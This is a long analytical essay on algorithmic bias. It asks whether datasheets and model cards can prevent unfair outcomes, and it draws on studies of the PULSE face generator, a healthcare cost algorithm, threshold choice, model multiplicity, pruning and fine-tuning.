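Some people appear in this table twice. A shop in a mostly white suburb could use a set of photographs that matched its customers exactly and still have too few of black people for the software to recognise them well. Only the last option aims directly at similar accuracy across groups. Two participants considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, but one dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too. Everyone in the table wanted to fix the imbalance, but some of their remedies could have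 left the software nearly as inaccurate for the smaller groups.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. When a dataset has too few photographs of a group, developers can compensate by giving those photographs more weight during training. A description of the original photographs would not show whether they had done so.

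*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 32,111 existing model cards on Hugging Face. Only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation, and the evaluations tended to give overall results without a breakdown by group. The researchers then added new cards to the site to find out how documentation affects behaviour outside a laboratory.

In November 2022 one of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and contained about 600 words on average. The team compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the change with downloads of 92 similar models that received no new card.

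They added the cards in two batches. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison group showed no clear change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% in the comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they added the second batch only a week later, so the holiday fell within that batch's three weeks too. They also mention the small number of models, which seems a better explanation of the inconsistency.

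Even a consistent rise in downloads would show little about fairness, because downloads can rise by the same amount whether misuse increases or decreases. Suppose developers download a model 1,000 times a week, including 50 times to screen benefit applications, for which it is unsuitable. A new card clearly warns against this use, so 40 of those 50 developers look elsewhere, but the card also attracts 330 people with suitable projects. Downloads rise by 29% to 1,290, and only 10 are for screening benefit applications. If the card had no warning and attracted 29% more people of every kind, downloads would also reach 1,290, but about 65 would be for screening benefit applications.

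Download counts also don't measure the use of documentation inside an organisation. The city would never publish its applicants' financial records, so download counts would not show the effect of a datasheet on its developers.

### Evidence from food labels

Food labels are much older than the dataset labels modelled on them, but the American experience is not very encouraging. Shen and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, report that the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. In random samples from 1994, the agency had found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling.

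The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015) summarises Heinzerling's explanation, which includes agencies' limited resources and food producers' disproportionate influence. Two injunctions don't prove that most labels are wrong, since an agency can also persuade companies to correct labels without going to court. But the vitamin figures suggest that errors were common when someone checked.

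Dataset documentation is harder to check than a food label. A laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C, but an outsider usually can't obtain the data behind a benefits tool. Shen and colleagues note that even with access to a trained model, confirming a description of its training data is extremely difficult.

Companies may also respond to a disclosure rule in ways that don't help the people it is meant to protect. When American manufacturers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods came to list it as an ingredient, which would leave people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. Shen and colleagues attribute the increase to companies facing a lower risk of a penalty if they declare too much than if they declare too little. A dataset's creator who feared blame could similarly list every bias imaginable, making it hard for a developer to find the one that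 matters.

In experiments, however, some food labels do change what shoppers choose. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (2021) combines 134 studies, many of them randomised trials. Warnings about particular nutrients multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, and traffic-light colours by 1.5. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, 78% would choose it with a warning and 60% with traffic-light colours.

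These labels show shoppers how to interpret the contents, whereas the nutrition facts panel mainly lists quantities. The coloured alerts on the redesigned dataset label are closer to the labels that worked in these studies. This is a reason to prefer the alerts to a page of statistics, although developers choosing data may not behave like shoppers choosing food.

Labels can also improve diets by leading manufacturers to change their recipes, even if shoppers keep buying the same products. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (2025), a modelling study for England, includes both this effect and changes in consumer choice. If a company removes salt to avoid a warning, people who never read labels benefit too. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023) reviews 39 articles on how manufacturers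 respond, more than half of them on Australia and New Zealand.

Repairing a dataset before releasing it is like changing a recipe. The Google team that reconsidered its choice of biographies while writing a data card did something similar. Documentation could be worthwhile for such a team even if hardly any developers read it.

The comparison with food has limits, however. Shoppers eat what they buy, so they have a personal reason to heed a warning. A developer who ignores a datasheet doesn't lose housing benefit, and the applicants who might lose it will probably never see the document. Shoppers can also choose another product, while the city has only one set of case files. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure puts little pressure on AI developers if every competing product relies on the same practices.

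### Outcomes for the people affected

None of these studies measured whether documentation made a tool's outcomes fairer. Boyd recorded what engineers said during an exercise, Liang and colleagues counted downloads, and the surveys of dataset cards examined only the documents. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence that developers' decisions led to better tools, or that better tools led to fairer treatment.

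Ceccon and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect support. Corrupting one group's targets often widened the gap between groups, so preventing such a fault should often keep the gap smaller. But the researchers had caused the damage themselves and knew exactly what was wrong, while a developer with a datasheet might not know.

An experiment could test whether documentation leads to better tools. Researchers could give many development teams the same flawed benefit files, provide half of the teams with a datasheet, and compare the finished models on applications whose true errors were known. If the models built with the datasheet had closer false positive rates for groups A and B, and missed no more errors than the other models, that would be good evidence that documentation can improve a tool. To establish that applicants also fared better, the researchers would have to study the tools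 in use at benefits offices and record whom the caseworkers investigated and what happened to those people.

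## The argument that bias lies in the whole system

Critics' main objection is that some bias would remain even if every dataset had a complete datasheet and every developer acted on it. Experiments showing that datasheets lead to better tools would not answer this objection. The version of the critics' argument below combines claims from several authors.

1. Algorithmic bias is a matter of outcomes: it consists of unfair differences in what happens to people.
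2. Outcomes depend jointly on the data, the tool's design and its deployment.
3. Dataset documentation describes only the data.
4. Nobody can find or fix a fault through a document that doesn't describe it.

Therefore, dataset documentation cannot address all algorithmic bias.

One example is enough to support the conclusion that documentation cannot prevent all bias. In the invented city, caseworkers doubled the disparity between the groups by dropping half of group A's flags, and no description of the old case files could have included this. But the critics have not shown how much bias documentation can prevent, which might be most of it or hardly any.

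### Where bias can come from

The idea that bias can arise outside the data is much older than datasheets. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum called a system biased if it discriminates against people systematically and unfairly. They distinguished three types of bias, which Stinson summarises. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers' own prejudices. Technical bias comes from the technology, for example a small screen that hides some of the options. Emergent bias appears when people use the finished system, as when it gives written instructions to people who cannot read. A description of the training data might reveal prejudice in old records, but it is unlikely to cover the screen or the instructions.

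Real cases don't always fit one type. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during drives and reported them to help a city plan road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the reports missed many potholes in poorer ones. This could be pre-existing bias, because wealth was already unequal, or technical bias, because the app needed a certain kind of phone. It could also be emergent bias, because the designers misjudged who would use the app. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* uses the same app to argue for representative datasets. On that reading the fault was in the data, and a datasheet could easily have recorded it, since one of its standard questions is whether a sample represents the larger set.

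Suresh and Guttag (2021) list seven sources of harm in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*. The table illustrates each with an example from the invented city.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately reflect an unfair world | Immigrants make more mistakes because the form comes in one language |
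| Representation bias | The data include too few people of some kind | Caseworkers seldom investigated students, so the files contain few of them |
| Measurement bias | The recorded details or target are poor substitutes for what matters, or differ in quality between groups | One district records slips that the others ignore |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same detail means different things | Irregular income suggests an error by a salaried applicant but not by a freelancer |
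| Learning bias | A choice in training widens the gap between groups | Developers aim for overall accuracy, and the model does badly on a small group |
| Evaluation bias | The test cases don't represent the people the tool will assess | The city tests the model only on applications that caseworkers chose to investigate |
| Deployment bias | People use the tool for something other than its intended purpose | Managers use the score to decide how long to suspend payments |

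A good datasheet for the case files could reveal the first three problems if its writer knew about them. It might also warn developers about freelancers' incomes and about testing only on investigated applications. It could not describe how the developers later trained the model or what managers did with the scores.

Suresh and Guttag use an invented example to explain why the source of a bias matters. A medical researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and adding the records of more women who had heart attacks improves it. A colleague's model for hiring laboratory technicians rates women as less suitable. The colleague also adds data on more women, but this doesn't help, because the model learns from people's ratings of candidates and the added ratings carry the same prejudice. Both faults are in the data, so the example supports the critics less than it may seem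 to. With a datasheet explaining where the ratings came from, the colleague could have avoided the wasted effort.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that a model does not merely reflect the bias in its dataset, because its design can add to the harm. To repair the data, Hooker writes, developers must know in advance which sensitive characteristics are responsible, and must have complete records of those characteristics and of every detail that could act as a proxy for them. Few organisations are likely to have such records. The Partnership on AI notes that when organisations ask people for demographic details, the answers are often incomplete and unreliable. Hooker therefore considers it easier in some cases to improve the model's design than to repair the data.

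Selbst and colleagues describe five traps for researchers who try to build fairness into a tool:

- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system in which fairness has to hold. Developers of a court tool might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain level if judges use the recommended thresholds, but the guarantee may fail if judges follow the recommendations only some of the time.
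- The portability trap is to move a tool into a setting that it doesn't suit. This can happen even between two courts.
- The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition of fairness as all there is to it. A hiring tool that wrongly approves a candidate costs the employer an extra interview, while a court tool that wrongly rates someone as high-risk may keep that person in jail. Mathematics alone cannot determine which errors matter most.
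- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the institution around it. Sentencing has several purposes, including rehabilitation, but a court with a risk score may come to care mainly about how dangerous a person is, because the score measures that.
- The solutionism trap is to forget that the best answer may not involve technology. The city might help immigrants more by translating its form.

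Selbst and colleagues were writing about supposedly fair algorithms, not datasheets. Documentation responds fairly directly to the portability trap, since it gives people in a new setting a chance to find out where the data came from. It offers much less protection against the ripple effect trap, because the city would have to observe its own caseworkers to learn how the tool had changed their work.

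### The dispute over PULSE

In June 2020 two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about the role of data after a program called PULSE produced embarrassing pictures. PULSE turns a heavily pixelated face into a sharp one, but it doesn't recover the original. It searches through the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate to find one that shrinks to the same pixels (Menon, Damian and colleagues, *PULSE*, 2020). StyleGAN was trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr.

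When someone gave PULSE a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it returned a picture of a white man. VentureBeat reported that PULSE also made Muhammad Ali white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair.

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange that followed. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed FFHQ, which mainly shows white people, and predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." Gebru had herself done much to promote better data documentation, including as lead author of the datasheets proposal.

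LeCun then denied having meant that data was the only cause of bias, and listed five causes: the data, the features that developers design, the model's architecture, the training objective and how the model is deployed. The two sides then disagreed mainly about emphasis. LeCun argued that data is the primary source of bias because modern networks learn from raw pictures and no longer depend on hand-designed features. He thought the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category of example appears during training. One reply pointed out that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's account relieves designers of responsibility for examining their own assumptions.

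Menon and colleagues tested several explanations for the pictures. Neither changing the region PULSE searched nor starting the search from many random points seemed to make a difference. PULSE found a matching face for 79% of photographs of Black people and 83% of photographs of white people, a gap they considered too small to be the main cause. They concluded that the bias came mainly from StyleGAN, and cited an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white.

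The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, he obtained more non-white faces from the same StyleGAN model and the same picture of Obama by searching differently, including from different random starting points. This conflicts with Menon and colleagues' result, but Klingemann posted examples without statistics, and Menon and colleagues gave no figures for their own test of starting points.

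Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) provide clearer evidence in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*. Their annotators judged 69% of the people in 1,000 FFHQ photographs to be white and 4% to be Black. A newer version of StyleGAN, trained on FFHQ, generated faces in about the same proportions. When Maluleke and colleagues trained it on a set of photographs in which 80% of the people were Black and 20% white, the generated faces followed those proportions too. LeCun's prediction about Senegal therefore looks reasonable.

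However, people who use such generators often apply truncation, a setting that makes the faces more convincing by keeping them closer to the average face. When Maluleke and colleagues applied fairly strong truncation to the generator trained on FFHQ, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0%. The dataset and the trained model had not changed, so the loss came from the choice to apply truncation. But with the mostly Black training set, truncated faces were predominantly Black. The result therefore depends on the dataset and the setting together, which is the sense of "jointly" in premise 2.

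Neither test of the newer StyleGAN involved PULSE itself. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) tested PULSE with a generator trained on a balanced set of pictures, half of them showing cats. PULSE then appeared to meet all three of the paper's fairness measures, except when the input was a single pixel. Balanced data may therefore make PULSE much fairer without any change to its search method.

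A datasheet for FFHQ that gave the racial percentages would have given PULSE's developers good reason to expect trouble. It would not have covered truncation, which is part of the generator. A balanced dataset would not make PULSE suitable for every use either. Many different faces produce the same few pixels when shrunk, so police officers who ran the program on security footage could end up looking for a person who doesn't exist.

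### Objections to the four premises

Premise 1, that bias is a matter of outcomes, is partly a choice of definition. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Global Health* describes algorithmic bias as a mathematical consequence of an algorithm and its data, independent of ethics. People then decide whether a particular bias is unfair. This definition is practical because developers can test a model for bias, as Buolamwini and Gebru tested face classifiers, before anybody uses it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, on hiring software, quotes a definition that refers to an algorithm's outputs but adds the moral condition that the unequal effects are unjustified.

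Critics can accept such a definition and replace "bias" with "unfair outcomes" throughout their argument. *Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) also distinguishes bias from unfairness. Even for people who care only about bias in the model, a document about the data would miss something, because the model's design also affects that bias.

Another objection to premise 1 is that unfairness can also lie in how someone reaches a decision. Selbst and colleagues point out that dismissing someone because of race is illegal, while dismissing the same person for another reason can be legal, although the outcome is identical. Ferrara describes how a model can favour a group because of one detail and penalise it because of another, so the effects cancel out in the overall results. Premise 1 is therefore too narrow, but if bias includes unfair procedures as well as unfair outcomes, a description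 of the data can miss even more of it.

LeCun's view that data is the primary source of bias is the main challenge to premise 2, and it has a good deal of support. In Suresh and Guttag's list, historical, representation and measurement bias all come from the data. Ceccon and colleagues widened some gaps between groups by tens of percentage points by corrupting only the training data. Some design faults also do harm only because of the data. For instance, a model trained for overall accuracy may neglect a group of applicants because the files contain so few of them.

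However, premise 2 doesn't rank the causes. To rank them, someone would have to count real failures by source. LeCun's tweets included no such count, and Suresh and Guttag don't estimate how common each of their seven sources is.

Suresh and Guttag, with LeCun's tweet in mind, also object to the phrase "data is biased". They don't call it false, but say it treats data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced it. O'Reilly's *Power, Harms, and Data* gives the example of segregated housing, which reflects many years of policies on lending, education and property that excluded Black people from white neighbourhoods. Correcting the housing records would not change the neighbourhoods. This is a fair criticism of people who think only about cleaning data, but it hardly applies to datasheets, which include questions about why and how people collected the data.

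Premise 3, that documentation describes only the data, is false as stated. Datasheets include a group of questions about uses, and the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild advises on deployment by warning against law enforcement uses.

A more accurate premise is that documentation describes the data and the uses its writer foresees, but not the particular tool someone builds later. One dataset may serve many tools. When the benefits office writes a datasheet for its case files, perhaps no one has yet chosen a threshold or told the caseworkers what to do with a flag. The office could add these facts once it knew them, but the datasheet would then describe the tool and its use as well as the dataset.

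Boyd's experiment is a counterexample to premise 4. The datasheet led one participant to worry about the shops' security cameras, which it didn't cover. A document can therefore lead a reader to notice a fault that it doesn't describe. But this effect isn't dependable, because a datasheet can also reassure readers, as it did another participant.

Developers don't always have to fix a fault where it arose. Suresh and Guttag suggest that deliberately including more or fewer people from certain groups might counteract historical bias, even if the original sample was accurate. They also say a more equal mix of groups could limit the harm done by choices in training. Shen and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which developers use reweighting during training to compensate for a shortage in the data.

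Premise 4 is more plausible if it means only that a document is not a *reliable* way to find or fix faults it doesn't describe. If the caseworkers kept dropping half of group A's flags, the developers could partly offset this by changing the data or the threshold, but somebody would first have to notice what the caseworkers were doing.

### Three conclusions of increasing strength

The most modest conclusion is that documentation is insufficient, in the sense that nobody can rely on it to address all bias. This conclusion draws on all four premises but needs only the weaker versions of premises 3 and 4. One real case can establish it, and Stinson's example of the Toronto schools is a good candidate. A careful datasheet for the pupils' names might have included a note that surnames can reveal ethnicity, but it would not have included a warning that the school boards would hire teachers too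 late for the classes at the end of the alphabet.

This conclusion would be false only if well-documented and repaired data prevented unfair outcomes however the tool was designed and wherever an institution used it. Even the inventors of dataset documentation don't believe that, so the conclusion is secure but not very informative.

Shen and colleagues make the stronger claim that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. This claim concerns datasets and models rather than documentation and effects on people, so it needs separate support.

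The claim that representative data is not sufficient depends on only part of premise 2. It would be true even if all bias came from data, because a perfectly representative dataset can still have wrong targets. Arriagada-Bruneau cites a study by Degelin and colleagues in which a system that recommended research grants remained biased against Black lead researchers even when the data was balanced and free of explicit signs of identity. Refuting the claim would require showing that representative data always produces an unbiased model, which is hard to imagine.

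The claim that representative data is not necessary doesn't follow from the four premises. It also requires that developers can make up for unrepresentative data, which Shen and colleagues support by reasoning about reweighting, not by experiment. To give FFHQ's Black faces the same total weight as its white faces, developers would have to count each one about 17 times as heavily. The model would still train on the same few Black people, and reweighting couldn't help if the dataset contained none.

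Ceccon and colleagues' tests support the claim better. In most of them, the gap didn't widen significantly even when the training data left out a disadvantaged group entirely. The claim would be false if models trained on unrepresentative data always stayed biased, whatever the developers did. If developers could compensate for such data only occasionally, the claim would be true but of little practical use, and collecting representative data would still be sensible.

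Neither half of Shen and colleagues' claim is a strong reason to give up documentation. Developers can give an under-represented group more weight only if they know it is under-represented, and a datasheet is one way to find out. However, Shen and colleagues do identify a limit, which is that an auditor needs access to the data or a sufficiently large random sample, not just a description, to measure how representative a dataset is.

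The argument's strongest conclusion is that documentation distracts people from worse problems. Arriagada-Bruneau criticizes technical responses to bias more broadly, arguing that people who treat bias as an isolated flaw tend to choose remedies that are technically manageable but do little about the institutions involved. Shen and colleagues warn that enforcing disclosure rules could take resources away from action against more harmful practices. They also cite the concern that transparency can create an illusion of change that suits large technology companies.

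None of the four premises concerns how people divide their time and money. The distraction claim therefore depends on two more: that documentation displaces other work, and that this other work would have prevented more harm. Public agencies that introduce datasheets at different times could provide evidence. If an agency spent less on monitoring its tools and handling appeals after introducing datasheets, and applicants fared worse as a result, that would support the claim. If spending on such work stayed the same or rose, documentation would not have displaced it there.

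Neither Arriagada-Bruneau nor Shen and colleagues offer measurements of this kind. Writing the documentation probably takes little time away from other work, since one Google team needed about 20 hours for its data card. A more serious risk is that a manager will treat a finished datasheet as proof that someone has dealt with bias.

Part of Arriagada-Bruneau's case favours documentation. It draws on Jamie Brandon's warning that developers who remove bias from a model may hide an injustice that their organisation ought to know about. If the city adjusted its scores until immigrants no longer stood out, managers might never learn that the form was the problem. A datasheet that recorded that the form was available in only one language would give them a chance to translate it.

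## Bias from choices made while building the tool

Developers who start from the same data can build tools that treat groups very differently. They choose what to predict, where to set the threshold and which model to use, and some now build on a general-purpose model that another company trained. A datasheet reveals the danger in some of these choices but not others.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

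Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to select patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

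The tool scored patients on the previous year's insurance claims, without using their race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

The target was each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and the tool predicted these about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

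The health system spends an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including poor access to transport, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. A tool that uses predicted cost to measure illness will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if its cost predictions are accurate.

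Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic identification. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%. No hospital made this change, and the simulation used patients' actual health, which a real tool would have to predict.

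A more realistic test was to train three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
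| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those identified. It also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, so it would have been less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and costs, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

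A datasheet for the insurance claims would have recorded the cost variable. The figures were sound, and a finance department could have used them to forecast next year's bills, but they were unsuitable as a measure of who needed care. A well-informed datasheet writer might have warned against this use, because researchers had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. To follow that warning, however, the manufacturer would have had to depart from the common industry practice of predicting costs.

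Obermeyer and colleagues describe the remedy as changing the data that developers give the algorithm, which partly supports the view that bias is a data problem. But the hospital already had the information on patients' health, so the developers needed to choose a different target rather than collect better records.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result for American tax audits. Models showed less disparity when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud. In the invented city, though, predicting the sum overpaid could disadvantage large families, so developers have to test each target on the people it will affect.

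### Moving the threshold

The disparity between groups can also change while every score stays the same. Suppose the city has 800 applicants in each group, and a new model scores them on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 80 in group B.

| Threshold | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B | Total investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 (50%) | 300 (37.5%) | 700 |
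| 75 | 200 (25%) | 50 (6.25%) | 250 |

If a budget cut left the city with enough staff for only 250 investigations, a manager might raise the threshold from 50 to 75. Applicants in group A would then be four times as likely as those in group B to be flagged, up from 1.3 times. Above a threshold of 80, the tool would flag nobody in group B. The gap between the groups' flag rates would grow less sharply, from 12.5 to 18.75 percentage points.

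This can happen even if the scores are perfectly reliable. Suppose a score of 60 means a 60% chance of an error in either group, and likewise for every other score. With a threshold of 50, the false positive rate is 25% in group A and 21.9% in group B. With a threshold of 75, the rates fall to 6.3% and 2.3%, but group A's is nearly three times group B's.

If a flag leads to an investigation, group A bears more of the burden. If it leads to extra help, as at the hospital, raising the threshold takes most of that help away from group B.

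A datasheet for the case files could not have revealed any of this, because it predated the scores and the threshold. It could at most have recorded that investigators found errors more often in one group, which would be a reason to test several thresholds. A model card could report the results of those tests, but someone would have to consult it again whenever a manager wanted to change the threshold.

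### Choosing between equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate and still make mistakes about different people. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) attributes this to the many choices developers still have after deciding what the model should predict. These include which details to give the model, which past cases to train it on, which type of model to use, and even which random numbers to start training from.

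The city's original tool, for example, wrongly flagged 40 people in group A and 80 in group B, and missed 40 errors in group A and 80 in group B. It made 240 mistakes in 2,000 applications, an accuracy of 88%. A model that wrongly flagged 60 people and missed 60 errors in each group would also make 240 mistakes, and it would flag the same proportion of each group as the original tool did.

| | Original model | Alternative model |
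|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| False positive rate, group A | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| False positive rate, group B | 10% | 7.5% |
| False discovery rate, group A | 40% | 60% |
| False discovery rate, group B | 40% | 30% |

The alternative model nearly equalises the false positive rates but makes a flag much less reliable in group A than in group B. The two models are equally accurate, so the city has to decide which inequality matters more. Both could come from the same case files, so no one could tell them apart from a datasheet for those files.

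*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites research on three datasets in which equally suitable models gave risk scores that varied by more than 10% for 82% to 100% of cases.

A developer who considers only accuracy is unlikely to come across the fairest model. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that choosing at random among about equally accurate models gave a much less fair model than deliberately searching for the fairest one. Their theory allows every possible combination of predictions for a given set of records, including some that no ordinary training method could produce, so developers may not achieve the full improvement in fairness.

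The lender Upstart provides a real example of such a search. It voluntarily let an independent monitor examine the model it used to assess loan applicants, and the monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than non-Hispanic white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its training settings. Black, Koepke and colleagues report that this produced several models with less disparity, whose performance was within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure.

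Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The two sides could not agree on how to decide whether two models performed comparably. The work had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

However, switching models can't solve every problem. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, studied programmes with more qualified candidates than places. In their simplest example, ten people compete for five places and six of the ten are qualified. There are 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person, but two models would produce at most two of them. In a healthcare case study, the researchers sampled many equally good models and still missed many of the less discriminatory selections.

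One explanation they give is that biased records can lead every good model to underrate the same qualified people. A datasheet describing how the records came about could alert developers to this and might save them a long search through models with the same fault.

### Compressing a model

Developers often compress a model so that it can run on a phone or another small device. One method is pruning, which removes the least important of the numerical weights that the model uses to make predictions. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested pruning on a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities.

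Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate rose by 49.54% of its original value for men and by only 6.32% for women. The researchers attribute this difference to the rarity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training data, compared with 14% for blond women. Pruning tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases while preserving it overall.

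The relative increases make the effect look larger than it was. The table converts them into the rates themselves.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, full model | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| False positive rate, pruned model | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| False negative rate, full model | 62.7% | 19.1% |
| False negative rate, pruned model | 67.9% | 26.8% |

Pruning made the classifier worse for both sexes, but the gap between them narrowed slightly on both measures. The gap in false positive rates between older and younger men widened, because the rate rose from 1.1% to 2.3% for older men and stayed at about 0.8% for younger men. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies existing bias, but these figures support that only for some comparisons.

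The full model already missed nearly two-thirds of blond men. A datasheet that included the 0.85% figure would have given developers good reason to expect this, and could have prompted them to test the pruned model on rare groups. But they could not have used it to predict how many errors pruning would add.

Later work found that developers can limit this bias. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) describes an experiment in which pruning increased bias and further training partly removed it. In another, the researchers stored a model's weights less precisely to save space, and the model was less biased when they used artificial images for this step instead of real ones. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) proposes criteria for identifying the images on which a model's predictions are likely to be biased, so that developers can counter the bias.

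According to Hooker's 2021 paper, the choices that can affect accuracy for under-represented groups include how long developers train a model and whether they use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much the model reveals about any individual in its training data. If a model learns common patterns before rare ones, for example, stopping training early would mainly harm people with unusual circumstances.

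### Building on a general-purpose model

Many developers now start with a language model that another organisation has pre-trained on a huge collection of text, rather than training one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. If bias passed from the pre-trained model to every tool built on it, removing that bias once, before fine-tuning, would be much more efficient than removing it from each tool.

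Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this idea with the language model RoBERTa. In one task, the model had to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. An employer might use such a tool to find candidates, and a woman would lose out if it failed to recognise that she was a surgeon.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers weakened the model's associations between occupations and gender. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Disparities were similar in a version of the model that had no pre-training.

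The fine-tuning data explained more of the difference between women's and men's recognition rates than the bias of the pre-trained model did. When the share of biographies using "she" in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher on average. A large reduction in the pre-trained model's bias was associated with an increase of only 0.5% in that ratio.

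A datasheet could easily list the share of women in each occupation, but when Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women, the disparities barely changed. Balancing the numbers doesn't remove differences in how people write about male and female surgeons, which a pre-trained model may pick up.

A second task, detecting abusive comments on Wikipedia, gave a similar result. The researchers removed from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned certain groups, but this reduced bias only in models without pre-training. The pre-trained model had probably learned from other text that people often use "gay" as an insult, and it classified the word as abusive even when it appeared alone. Skipping pre-training would have been a poor remedy because it reduced accuracy on the original data from 94.3% to 67.4%.

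A tool's developers would therefore need to know about both datasets, and even then a simple correction might fail. The experiments covered only two tasks, both in English, and RoBERTa is tiny by current standards.

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reduce bias, then fine-tuned it again for another task without that aim. They found that the earlier step could make the final model less biased. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their results, because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had already learned.

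### When the prompt is the design

An employer or benefits office can also use a language model without training it, by writing a prompt that describes how to assess each application. The organization usually doesn't see the model's training data, and it has no fine-tuning data of its own to document.

The city then makes many of its design choices in the prompt. If it asks whether an application looks suspicious, the model has to interpret "suspicious" and may rely on stereotypes about foreign names. If the city instead asks which required documents are missing, a caseworker can check the answer against a list. An instruction to flag only the clearest cases acts as a threshold, but nobody knows exactly where that threshold is.

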